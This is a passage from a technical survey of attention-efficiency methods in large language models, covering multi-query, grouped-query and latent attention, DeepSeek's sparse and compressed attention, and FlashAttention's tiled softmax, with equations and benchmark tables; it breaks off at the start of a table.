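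These are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which has 8 key-value heads according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same cache sizes for it and puts its weights at 140 GB. *DeServe* (2025) reports 1.25 GB for 4,096 tokens, the same amount in binary gigabytes. If every head had its own keys and values, the cache for a single very long text would be about two and a half times as large as the weights.

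### One set of keys and values for all heads

*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all heads share a single set of keys and values. This shrinks the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads, and every head uses each number the chip loads from it.

Shazeer estimated how many memory accesses generation needs per arithmetic operation. For a text of *n* tokens, a model of width *d* with *h* heads, and a batch of *b* texts, the ratios are roughly

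$$\text{full attention: } \frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b} \qquad\quad \text{multi-query: } \frac{1}{d} + \frac{n}{dh} + \frac{1}{b}$$

leaving out constant factors. The 70-billion-parameter model above has a width of 8,192. With 4,096 tokens and a batch of 128, its ratio is about 0.51 with full attention and 0.016 with multi-query attention. Shazeer noted that a chip's capacity for arithmetic can be a hundred times its capacity for memory access, so it spends most of its time waiting if the ratio is far above 0.01.

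He tested the idea on a translation model with 211 million parameters and a language model with 192 million, both with eight heads of 128 dimensions each. Sharing removes some parameters, so he widened the feed-forward layers to compensate. He also tried the simpler approach of using fewer or narrower heads to make the cache equally small.

| Attention | Key numbers stored per token and layer | Translation (BLEU) | Language model (perplexity) |
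|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 8 heads of 128 | 1,024 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Multi-query, 8 query heads of 128 | 128 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| Full, 1 head of 128 | 128 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| Full, 8 heads of 16 | 128 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

Multi-query attention reduced quality slightly, but much less than the alternatives with the same cache size did. The models evidently benefited more from having many different queries than from having many different keys and values.

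When the decoder translated 1,024 sequences at once, its time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Training time per token barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds, because a model in training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so the chip can use each key and value it loads for many queries.

### PaLM and the cost of serving

Google used multi-query attention in PaLM in April 2022. According to *Transformer models*, PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* estimate, more than four times as much as Gopher's.

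Seven months later, Pope and colleagues showed why the choice mattered for running the model. They calculated that a model of more than 500 billion parameters with full multi-head attention would need a 3-terabyte cache for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each. This cache would be three times the size of the model's weights, and the chips would have to load all of it at every generation step.

However, a model this large has to be split across many chips, 64 in the main tests by Pope and colleagues. With full attention, each chip can store the keys and values of different heads. Multi-query attention has only one key-value head, so under the same arrangement every chip needs its own copy, and the saving disappears. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip the cache for a different part of the batch. The chips then have to exchange more data, but only for the newest token of each text, which is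 tiny compared with the cache.

With 30 percent of memory set aside for the cache and a batch of 512, full attention could handle texts of up to 330 tokens. Multi-query attention with a copy of the cache on every chip could handle only 165, because PaLM's heads were twice as wide as those of the full-attention version. Splitting the batch across the chips raised the multi-query limit to 10,700 tokens.

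The speedup depended on the length of the text. It was small for short texts because the feed-forward layers took up almost all the time. During prefill, the two kinds of attention were about equally fast.

### Groups of heads

In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues at Google proposed a compromise between multi-head and multi-query attention. Grouped-query attention divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. With 64 query heads and 8 groups, heads 1 to 8 share the first set of keys and values, heads 9 to 16 the second, and so on. One group gives multi-query attention, and 64 groups give multi-head attention.

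They also showed that developers could convert an existing model instead of training a new one. The conversion averages the matrices that produce the keys within each group, and does the same for the values. For a group of eight heads, the new key matrix is

$$W_K^{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} W_K^{(i)}$$

The query matrices stay as they were. Averaging the original key and value matrices worked better than keeping those of one head, which worked better than starting with random matrices. The converted model then trains for a further 5 percent of the original number of steps to adapt to its new structure. For T5-XXL, the largest version of T5, this took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPU v3. Doubling the extra training to 10 percent brought little improvement.

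Ainslie and colleagues compared the converted models on five summarization datasets, one translation dataset and one question-answering dataset:

| Model | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, full attention | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5-XXL, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| T5-XXL, multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-Large, full attention | 0.37 | 46.0 |

With 8 groups, the model was more than five times as fast as the original and scored only 0.1 points lower. Multi-query attention was slightly faster but lost 0.6 points. Both converted models were faster and better than the much smaller T5-Large, so shrinking the cache was a better way to gain speed than using a smaller model.

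Multi-query attention could also make training unstable. When Ainslie and colleagues trained several T5-Large models with it from scratch, the loss often spiked, and the finished models diverged as soon as they were trained further on long inputs. Models converted to multi-query attention were more stable but still gave variable results, while those converted to grouped-query attention appeared stable. PaLM showed that multi-query attention can work in a very large model, but a laboratory without Google's experience might reasonably have worried about using it.

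The evidence had some gaps. Most of the tests were summarization tasks scored by word overlap, a measure that Ainslie and colleagues called flawed. They did not compare their models with a grouped model trained from scratch, and every model they tested had both an encoder and a decoder, unlike most language models by then.

### Llama 2 and the eight-chip server

Two months later, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) filled some of those gaps. To choose the model's design, Meta trained 30-billion-parameter decoder-only models with each kind of attention on 150 billion tokens, widening the feed-forward layers to keep the total size similar. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, full attention scored 75.1 percent, grouped-query attention 75.4 and multi-query attention 74.5. On a set of harder science questions, the scores were 43.0, 42.5 and 41.9. Grouped-query attention matched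 full attention on most tests and beat multi-query attention on average, although differences this small in single runs could partly be chance.

In a speed test on eight chips with texts of 2,048 tokens, the full-attention model ran out of memory at a batch size of 128, while the other two did not.

The number of chips also explains why Meta chose eight key-value heads instead of one. Meta served its largest models on machines with eight chips and split the heads between them. Multi-query attention would have needed a copy of its single head on each chip, so the cache would have been as large as with eight different heads. Meta could have split the batch instead, as Google had, but judged that this would complicate the service and work only for large batches. With eight groups, each chip holds a different head, so the model gets better quality for the same memory.

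The Falcon team had arrived at the same design independently, also by matching the number of key-value heads to the number of chips. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) lists 232 query heads and 8 key-value heads for Falcon-180B, which makes the cache 29 times smaller. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* describes the team's tests of the idea in models of 3 billion parameters, without replacing the parameters this removed. The average score on the main set of tasks was 54.4 percent with full attention, 54.6 with eight key-value heads and 52.7 with one, all within the margin of error. The error in predicting text rose from 0.807 to 0.819 with eight heads and to 0.825 with one. Both increases were larger than the team's threshold for a real difference, so sharing seems to make the model worse if the developer does not use the saved parameters elsewhere.

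Grouped-query attention therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, or perhaps slightly less. That measure counts only training compute, so it excludes a fivefold gain in generation speed.

### The spread of both variants

Llama 2 used grouped-query attention only in its 34- and 70-billion-parameter versions, where the cache was the largest problem. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, October 2023) used it in a small model to speed up generation. By July 2024, all three sizes of Llama 3 had eight key-value heads. The largest has 128 query heads, so its cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if each query head had its own keys and values.

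| | Multi-query attention | Grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | November 2019 | May 2023 |
| First frontier use | April 2022 (PaLM) | November 2023 at the latest (Falcon-180B) |
| Gap | 29 months | 6 months or less |
| Majority use | Never | Probably 2024 |

Llama 2 70B came out only two months after the paper by Ainslie and colleagues, but it falls just short of frontier scale, taken here as a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6*ND* estimate, less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 had passed in March 2023. Falcon-180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough unless GPT-4 used more than about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The date the method was first published is also uncertain, because Ainslie and colleagues credit Markus Rabe with developing it independently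 and publishing code that may be slightly older than their paper.

The best evidence that most models use grouped-query attention is again the *Transformer++* comparison, in which four of the five open models from 2024 use it. Some developers were slower to change. Google's first Gemma models, from early 2024, used full attention at 7 billion parameters and multi-query attention at 2 billion, according to *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025). OLMo 2 still had full attention in January 2025, but Raschka notes that a 32-billion-parameter version with grouped queries followed three months later.

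### Why the idea waited

The main idea, sharing keys and values between heads, was published in November 2019. Grouped-query attention reached a frontier-scale run about four years later, a longer delay than for any component covered so far except gating, if gating is dated from its first use in convolutional networks. The short gap after May 2023 covers only the last step, from a version with known drawbacks to one without them.

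Sharing keys and values probably caught on late because it saved little until many people used large models or gave them long texts. Shazeer's twelvefold speed-up came with texts of only 128 tokens, but he was processing 1,024 of them at once. A laboratory that trained a model mainly to publish test results had no such load, and would have lost a little quality for a saving it did not need. The saving matters more to a company serving a chatbot to the public. The length of text a model could read also doubled from 2,048 tokens in the first LLaMA to 4,096 in Llama 2, and Touvron and colleagues gave growing context windows and batch sizes as reasons for sharing keys and values.

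This explanation is an inference from the timing and the measurements, and cost was not the only obstacle. Multi-query attention was sometimes unstable, and it saved memory only with a special arrangement across chips. Grouped-query attention removed both problems just as demand for cheap generation was rising, so demand alone doesn't explain its quick adoption.

### Combining grouped queries with other savings

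Grouped-query attention reduces only one factor in the formula for the cache's size, the number of key-value heads. Developers can also reduce the other factors. For example, they can halve the remaining cache by storing each number in one byte instead of two.

Sliding-window attention reduces the number of tokens in the cache, because a layer that attends only to the most recent part of the text can discard older keys and values. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 both combine such windows with grouped queries. According to Raschka, five out of every six layers in Gemma 3 attend to only the latest 1,024 tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole text. For a text of 131,072 tokens, this cuts the cache to about 17 percent of the size it would be without windows. Raschka reports that Google found little effect on quality in its own tests. Mistral, however, appears to have dropped the windows by Mistral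 Small 3.1 in 2025. Raschka suspects that ordinary grouped-query attention let Mistral use faster code, since a smaller cache does not always mean a shorter wait for the user.

Llama 4, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS use grouped-query attention. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 instead store a compressed version of the keys and values, from which each head can recover its own.

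## Compressing keys and values (multi-head latent attention)

Grouped-query attention shrinks the KV cache by having several heads share the same keys and values. Multi-head latent attention shrinks it further by storing one short vector per token, from which the model can derive separate keys and values for each head. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in May 2024 with its model DeepSeek-V2.

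### One short vector per token

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations for V2's successor, which has 128 heads of 128 numbers each and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers. Let *h* be the vector that an attention layer receives for one token. A learned matrix first reduces it to 512 numbers, called the latent vector:

$$c = W_D\,h$$

For each head *i*, two further matrices turn the latent vector into a key and a value:

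$$k_i = W_{K,i}\,c, \qquad v_i = W_{V,i}\,c$$

The system stores *c* and discards the rest. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the compression as splitting one large matrix into two thinner ones. In V3, the thin matrices have about 20 million parameters per layer, while ordinary key and value matrices for the same heads would have 235 million.

The keys and values of all heads come to 32,768 numbers per token, but they are all computed from the same 512 numbers, so they can't vary independently. DeepSeek assumes that attention doesn't need them to. Even in full attention they aren't fully independent, because they are computed from the 7,168 numbers in the residual stream.

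Grouped-query attention can be seen as a restricted version of the same idea. It also stores a shorter vector and expands it for all the heads, but only by copying, so every head in a group gets the same key. Latent attention learns the expansion, so each head can have a different key.

V3 also compresses each token's queries to 1,536 numbers, which saves memory during training. This has no effect on the cache, because the model never stores queries for later tokens.

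### Folding the matrices together

Rebuilding the keys and values of every earlier token for each new one would take a great deal of arithmetic. In V3 it would cost 16.8 million multiplications per earlier token in each layer. The model can avoid this by doing the multiplications in a different order. Leaving word order aside for the moment, the score between a new token's query and an earlier token's key is

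$$q_i^T k_i = q_i^T\,(W_{K,i}\,c) = (W_{K,i}^T\,q_i)^T\,c$$

On the right-hand side, the model multiplies the query by the rebuilding matrix once and then compares the result directly with every stored latent vector. The same trick works for the values. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is the attention weight on token *j*, then

$$\sum_j a_j\,W_{V,i}\,c_j = W_{V,i}\sum_j a_j\,c_j$$

so the model can average the latent vectors first and expand only the average. As *LIMINAL* (2025) notes, developers can combine the two rebuilding matrices with the neighbouring query and output matrices. Each earlier token then costs 131,072 multiplications per layer, 128 times fewer than rebuilding.

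In this folded form, all the heads use the same stored vector, as they do in multi-query attention. This takes more computation, because each head processes 512 numbers instead of 128. When the model processes a prompt or trains on a whole text, rebuilding the keys and values usually takes less computation, because the model rebuilds them once per token and then uses them for many queries. The software therefore needs two ways of computing the same attention layer.

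### A separate key for position

Rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, get in the way of this folding. With the query at position *m* and the key at position *n*, the score becomes

$$(R_m q_i)^T (R_n W_{K,i}\,c) = q_i^T\,R_{n-m}\,W_{K,i}\,c$$

The rotation *R* now comes between the query and the rebuilding matrix, and it is different for every distance. Matrix multiplications can't be reordered freely, so the model would need a different folded query for each distance. Storing the rotated keys would avoid that, but they take up 16,384 numbers per token, which would undo most of the saving.

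*DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, outlines the solution, which is to handle position separately. Each head gets a second, smaller query of 64 numbers. The model also computes one extra key of 64 numbers per token directly from *h*, and all heads share it. Only these extra parts rotate. With *C* marking the content parts and *R* the rotated ones, the score is

$$\frac{q_i^C \cdot k_i^C + q_i^R \cdot k^R}{\sqrt{128 + 64}}$$

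The first product contains no rotation, so its weight matrices can still be merged into one. The second uses a key small enough to store without compression.

Position therefore affects only a third of the numbers in each comparison. GPT-NeoX-20B and MiniMax-M1 also left part of each head unrotated, though they had no compressed keys to accommodate. The separation also made it simpler to extend V3 to longer texts, because DeepSeek had to adjust only the shared rotary key. DeepSeek trained the model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, then used YaRN to reach 32,000 and later 128,000, with 1,000 training steps for each extension.

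### The size of the cache

For each token and layer, V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers. The table compares this with other kinds of attention in a model of the same shape, with 61 layers and two bytes per number.

| Attention | Numbers per token and layer | Cache for one text of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 128 key-value heads | 32,768 | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 33 GB |
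| Latent | 576 | 9.2 GB |
| Multi-query, 1 key-value head | 256 | 4.1 GB |

Latent attention reduces the cache by 98 percent compared with full attention, but by only 72 percent compared with eight shared heads, which a developer in 2024 would more likely have used. With heads of 128 numbers, multi-query attention stores less than half as much as latent attention, although vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, describes latent attention as the more memory-efficient of the two.

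Latent attention also does more arithmetic with each number it loads. In the folded form, each of the 128 heads uses 576 stored numbers to compute its score and reuses 512 of them to compute its average. Full attention does about one arithmetic operation per byte loaded, while latent attention does about 240, just enough to keep the arithmetic units of Google's TPU v4 busy.

### Quality compared with other attention

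According to Raschka, grouped-query attention did worse than full attention in DeepSeek's tests for its V2 paper, while latent attention did slightly better than full attention. He thinks this is probably why DeepSeek chose latent attention, but he wishes the paper had also compared the cache sizes of latent and grouped-query attention.

Other developers got different results from the first of these findings. In Meta's tests for Llama 2 and the Falcon team's tests, models with eight key-value heads scored about as well as models with full attention. The tests used different models, data and benchmarks, so the results don't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's. Still, DeepSeek was testing its own method, and developers who had already found grouped queries harmless had less reason to switch to it.

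It is also odd for a compressed version to outperform the original. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that each head in V3 compares 192 numbers rather than the usual 128, so latent attention isn't simply full attention with less memory. The V3 report claims only that performance is comparable to full attention.

V3's base model scored 87.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 84.4 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention. This doesn't show that latent attention is better, because V3 also had mixture-of-experts layers, different training data and an additional training task of predicting the token after next. Latent attention's compute-equivalent gain is probably close to 1, as for grouped-query attention, because its main benefit comes when the model generates text.

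### Spread to other developers

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, seven months after V2. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* estimate. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3 therefore used slightly less than a tenth of Llama's training compute and falls just short of frontier scale.

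| | Multi-head latent attention |
|---|---|
| Publication date | May 2024 (DeepSeek-V2) |
| First frontier use | None documented (DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 comes close) |
| Majority use | Not reached |

The estimates are too rough for such a narrow miss to matter much. If V3 counts as a frontier model, latent attention went from publication to frontier use in seven months, while RMSNorm and multi-query attention took two years or more. DeepSeek both invented the method and trained the model, so it did not have to wait for another laboratory to adopt it.

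According to Raschka, V3 became widely known only in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it. Moonshot AI used latent attention in Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that combines parts of latent attention and grouped-query attention. All its heads share a separate rotary key, as in DeepSeek's design, and groups of query heads share a key-value head.

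Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 model releases from 14 families and found that attention designs were becoming more diverse. They selected the releases by hand, so their survey doesn't measure market share. Raschka still calls grouped-query attention the new standard replacement for full attention.

### Why many developers kept grouped queries

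Llama 4 came out in April 2025, when V3's design was public and well known. Raschka finds the two models very similar overall, but Meta kept grouped-query attention.

He describes latent attention as more complex to implement, and it does require two forms of the same computation. Splitting the model across chips is also harder. With eight key-value heads, each chip in Meta's eight-chip servers stores only one head, or 256 numbers per token and layer. A latent vector can't be divided this way because every head needs all of it, so each chip must store all 576 numbers, more than twice as many as with grouped queries. Splitting the batch instead would avoid the copies, but Meta had already decided against that for Llama 2.

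Latent attention is also awkward to combine with QK-norm, which stops attention scores from growing too large by normalizing the queries and keys. Normalizing a key requires its length, so with latent attention the model would have to rebuild the key or store 128 lengths for every token, one per head. *Motif 3* instead uses QK-Clip. After each training step, QK-Clip scales down the query and key matrices of any head whose largest score exceeded a limit. It leaves the rotary key alone, since changing that would affect every head.

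Developers who kept grouped queries also had other ways to save memory. On long texts, for example, Gemma 3's sliding windows save more than switching from eight shared heads to latent attention would. No developer is known to have published all its reasons for keeping grouped queries, so it's hard to tell which reasons mattered most.

### Reading only some of the tokens

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek addressed this with sparse attention, in which the model reads only the entries that seem relevant. DeepSeek released an experimental version in September 2025 and described the method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

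A small additional network, the lightning indexer, first gives every earlier token *s* a relevance score for the current token *t*:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has its own small queries *q* and keys *k*, and the weights *w* determine how much each of its heads counts. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens. The indexer still has to score every token, but it needs much less computation than the main attention because it has few heads and can use one-byte numbers.

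This saves computation and memory traffic but not storage. The system has to keep every latent vector because a token that is irrelevant now might be relevant later. The indexer must also store its own keys.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an already trained model, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages:

1. **Warm-up:** DeepSeek froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to imitate the existing attention weights, summed over all heads. This took 2.1 billion tokens.
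2. **Sparse training:** The main attention began reading only the selected tokens, and DeepSeek trained the whole model to adapt. This took 943.7 billion tokens.

Together the two stages used about 6 percent as many tokens as V3's original training. Ainslie and colleagues had converted a model to grouped queries with about 5 percent of its original training steps, so large changes to attention don't always require training a new model.

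Latent attention suited this change well because sparse attention runs efficiently only if many queries share each entry the chip loads, and in the folded form all 128 heads use the same latent vector.

The sparse model performed about as well as its predecessor on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. After the same post-training, the two also had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models. On AA-LCR, an outside test with long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. These comparisons are better evidence than usual because the attention mechanism was the only architectural change, although the sparse model had received additional training.

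### From latent attention to DeepSeek-V4

At a million tokens, a cache like V3's would take up about 70 GB for a single text. According to vLLM, memory was still a serious constraint at that length, and so was computation, even with sparse attention. DeepSeek changed its attention again for V4 in 2026.

*DeepSeek-V4* lists the mixture-of-experts design and the extra prediction task among the parts it took over from V3, but not latent attention. In its place are two kinds of layer that merge neighbouring tokens into one cache entry. Compressed sparse attention merges small blocks of tokens and then uses an indexer to select among the merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger blocks and reads all the resulting entries. For the second kind, the entry for a block is

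$$C_{\text{block}} = \sum_{j \in \text{block}} S_j \odot C_j$$

where *C<sub>j</sub>* is a short vector for token *j*. The weights *S<sub>j</sub>* come from a softmax over the tokens in the block, with a separate weight for each number in the vector. The smaller V4 model has 21 layers with an indexer that selects 512 entries, and 20 layers that merge 128 tokens at a time, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). At a million tokens, a layer of the second kind has only about 7,800 merged entries to read.

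Merging tokens loses detail. It can also stop a query from reading earlier tokens in its own block, because the merged entry may contain later tokens, which the query must not see. Both kinds of layer therefore also keep ordinary entries for the most recent tokens.

Sources disagree about whether V4 still has latent attention. Raschka calls its cache entries "MLA-style" (MLA is short for multi-head latent attention), and NVIDIA's documentation for *DeepSeek-V4* describes a mix of latent and compressed sparse attention. Judging by the equations in the V4 report, DeepSeek appears to have kept the short shared vector but dropped the step that rebuilds separate keys and values from it. All heads use each merged entry directly as both key and value. This resembles the folded form of latent attention, but V4 also uses it in training.

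V4 encodes position by rotating the last 64 numbers of each entry instead of using a separate rotary key. The entries also serve as values, so the attention output is rotated too, and the model applies an opposite rotation to it so that only relative positions remain. Because V4 has no hidden keys to rebuild, it can normalize queries and entries directly, so DeepSeek did not use QK-Clip.

| Compared with V3.2, at one million tokens | Computation per new token | KV cache |
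|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (49 billion active parameters) | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (13 billion active parameters) | 10% | 7% |

DeepSeek also estimates that V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size of a common grouped-query cache that has eight heads of 128 numbers and uses two bytes per number. Merging tokens accounts for only part of this reduction, because V4 also stores most numbers in one byte, which by itself nearly halves the cache. The smaller V4 base model outperformed V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests, but it also had a different residual stream, a different training algorithm and about twice as much training text, so the new attention may have contributed little to the improvement.

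DeepSeek had revised the design again by September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which all but two layers use a second version of compressed sparse attention. The model is split into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. Unlike the encoder in the 2017 transformer, this one doesn't let tokens attend to later ones.

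## Computing attention without storing the full matrix (FlashAttention)

FlashAttention computes the 2017 attention formula faster and with less memory, without changing the model. Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced it in May 2022 in the paper *FlashAttention*.

### Fast and slow memory

Most language models are trained on GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar chips. A GPU has a large main memory, which holds the model and its data, and small on-chip memories next to the arithmetic units. Dao and colleagues give these figures for Nvidia's A100:

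| Memory | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 40 to 80 GB | 1.5 to 2.0 TB per second |
| On-chip memory | 192 KB in each of 108 processors, about 21 MB in total | About 19 TB per second |

A GPU program, called a kernel, loads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, computes, and writes the results back. Ordinary attention uses three kernels in turn. The first multiplies queries by keys and writes a table with a score for every pair of tokens. The second reads this table and writes a table of softmax weights. The third reads the weights and uses them to average the values.

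At 8,192 tokens, each table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB per head in two-byte numbers, more than six times the A100's on-chip memory. The kernels write and read two such tables, so they move 537 MB per head, while the queries, keys, values and outputs total only about 8 MB for a head with 128 numbers per token. Moving 537 MB takes 0.27 milliseconds at the A100's top memory speed. The matrix multiplications would take only 0.11 milliseconds at its peak of 312 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than half the time.

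Storing the softmax weights is also a problem, because the backward pass uses them again. In a model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, keeping them all for a single text of 8,192 tokens would take 687 GB, more than eight times the memory of the larger A100.

### Computing a softmax in pieces

FlashAttention avoids these tables by working on small blocks, or tiles, that fit in on-chip memory. The softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on a sum over the whole row, so the chip seems to need every score before it can finish any weight. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before exponentiating, because *e*⁸⁹ is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. The subtraction doesn't change the weights, but finding the largest score seems to require another pass over the row.

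Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, showed how to find the maximum and the sum in a single pass. Their method keeps a running maximum *m* and a running sum ℓ, and corrects the sum whenever a larger score appears. For a new score *x*,

$$m' = \max(m, x), \qquad \ell' = \ell\,e^{m-m'} + e^{x-m'}$$

This reduced the number of memory accesses per entry from four to three. FlashAttention also applies the correction to the weighted sum of the values, so it never needs the whole row at once.

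Suppose a query's scores for four tokens are 2, 1, 4 and 3, and the tokens' values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The chip processes two tokens at a time:

| Step | Maximum | Sum | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block (scores 2 and 1) | 2 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 1 × 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36 |
| Correct for the new maximum, multiplying by *e*²⁻⁴ = 0.135 | 4 | 0.185 | 2.35 |
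| Add the second block (scores 4 and 3) | 4 | 0.185 + 1.368 = 1.553 | 2.35 + 1 × 30 + 0.368 × 40 = 47.06 |

Dividing 47.06 by 1.553 gives 30.3. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of 8.7, 3.2, 64.4 and 23.7 percent, and the weighted average of the values is also 30.3. The results agree exactly, apart from rounding, because multiplying *e*<sup>*x*−2</sup> by *e*<sup>2−4</sup> gives *e*<sup>*x*−4</sup>, the number a program with the whole row would have used.

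### The full algorithm

With this method, one kernel can do all the work of attention:

1. Load a block of queries, typically 64 or 128 of them, into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of keys and values.
3. Compute the scores for this block, then update each query's maximum, sum and weighted sum of values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining blocks of keys and values.
5. Divide each weighted sum by its softmax sum and write only the result to main memory.

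The scores and weights never leave the chip. In a language model, the kernel can also skip blocks that contain only later tokens, because the mask hides those tokens anyway.

Dao and colleagues calculated how much data each method moves. For *N* tokens, heads of *d* numbers and on-chip memory for *M* numbers, the amounts grow as

$$\text{standard: } Nd + N^2 \qquad\quad \text{FlashAttention: } \frac{N^2 d^2}{M}$$

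With *d* = 64, *d*² is 4,096. On-chip memory of 100 KB holds about 50,000 two-byte numbers, roughly twelve times *d*², so memory traffic falls roughly twelvefold, ignoring constant factors. The FlashAttention paper also proved that no exact method can improve on this traffic's growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

The backward pass needs the weights that FlashAttention has discarded, so the kernel computes them again. It keeps the queries, keys and outputs, along with each query's maximum and sum. The second version of FlashAttention combines the last two into one number, *L* = *m* + ln ℓ, from which it can recover the weight of token *j* for query *i* directly:

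$$P_{ij} = e^{S_{ij} - L_i}$$

For a text of 8,192 tokens, this means storing 8,192 extra numbers per head instead of 67 million.

One step still appears to need a whole row. Write *dP* for the gradient of the weights. The gradient of the scores is then

$$dS_{ij} = P_{ij}\,(dP_{ij} - D_i), \qquad D_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,dP_{ij}$$

But *dP*<sub>ij</sub> is the dot product of the output's gradient with value *j*, and the weighted sum of the values is the output. *D*<sub>i</sub> is therefore the dot product of the output and its gradient, two short vectors that the kernel already has.

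Dao and colleagues measured both passes for a medium-sized GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but finished in less than a fifth of the time, so FLOP counts alone don't predict its speed.

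Much of this method existed by December 2021. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory*, also processed attention in blocks and recomputed the weights in the backward pass. At 16,384 tokens, they reduced attention's extra memory 59-fold for running a model and 32-fold for computing gradients. But their version ran at about the same speed as standard attention, because they aimed to reduce the memory needed at any one time rather than memory traffic. It kept a temporary output for every block and combined them at the end, whereas FlashAttention updates a single output as it goes. FlashAttention's main advance in 2022 was therefore to design the whole computation around memory traffic.

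### Speed in training

| Task | Text length | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 tokens | Nvidia's record-setting code | 1.15 times |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 1.7 times |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 3.0 to 3.5 times |
| Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs | 1,024 to 4,096 | Standard attention | 2.4 times |

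The paper's abstract gives the threefold speedup for GPT-2, but Megatron-LM is the fairer comparison because Nvidia had already optimized it. Each GPT-2 model's perplexity differed by at most 0.1 across the three programs.

Developers could also use the savings to train on longer texts. With FlashAttention, a small GPT-2 that read 4,096 tokens at a time trained in 3.6 days and reached a perplexity of 17.5. With Megatron-LM, the same model read 1,024 tokens at a time, took 4.7 days and reached a worse perplexity of 18.2. A transformer using FlashAttention was also the first to do better than chance on Path-X, with 61.4 percent of its answers correct. In that task, a model must tell whether a path connects two points in an image of 16,384 pixels.

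Most earlier attempts to speed up attention approximated the formula to reduce arithmetic. According to Dao and colleagues, many of these methods saved no time in practice because they ignored memory traffic. Some did run faster. On the Long Range Arena benchmark, Linformer was 2.5 times as fast as standard attention, but its average accuracy was 54.9 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for standard attention. FlashAttention was almost as fast as Linformer and scored 59.8 percent. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, also finds that exact attention became competitive in speed with the approximations. The approximations still had an advantage on longer texts because FlashAttention's arithmetic grows with the square of the length.

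The benefit depends heavily on text length. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, measured training speed for a GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters, in trillions of operations per second on each A100:

| Text length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 8,192 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |

Version 2 made training 1.4 times as fast at the shorter length and three times as fast at the longer one. Larger models gain less at a given length because attention is a smaller share of their computation. By Dao's formula for counting operations, attention adds about 62 percent to the other arithmetic in this small model at 8,192 tokens, but only about 3 percent in a model of GPT-3's size at 2,048 tokens.

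### Four versions for three generations of chips

On current chips, well-written matrix multiplications reach 80 to 90 percent of peak speed. FlashAttention started well below that:

| Version | Published | Chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
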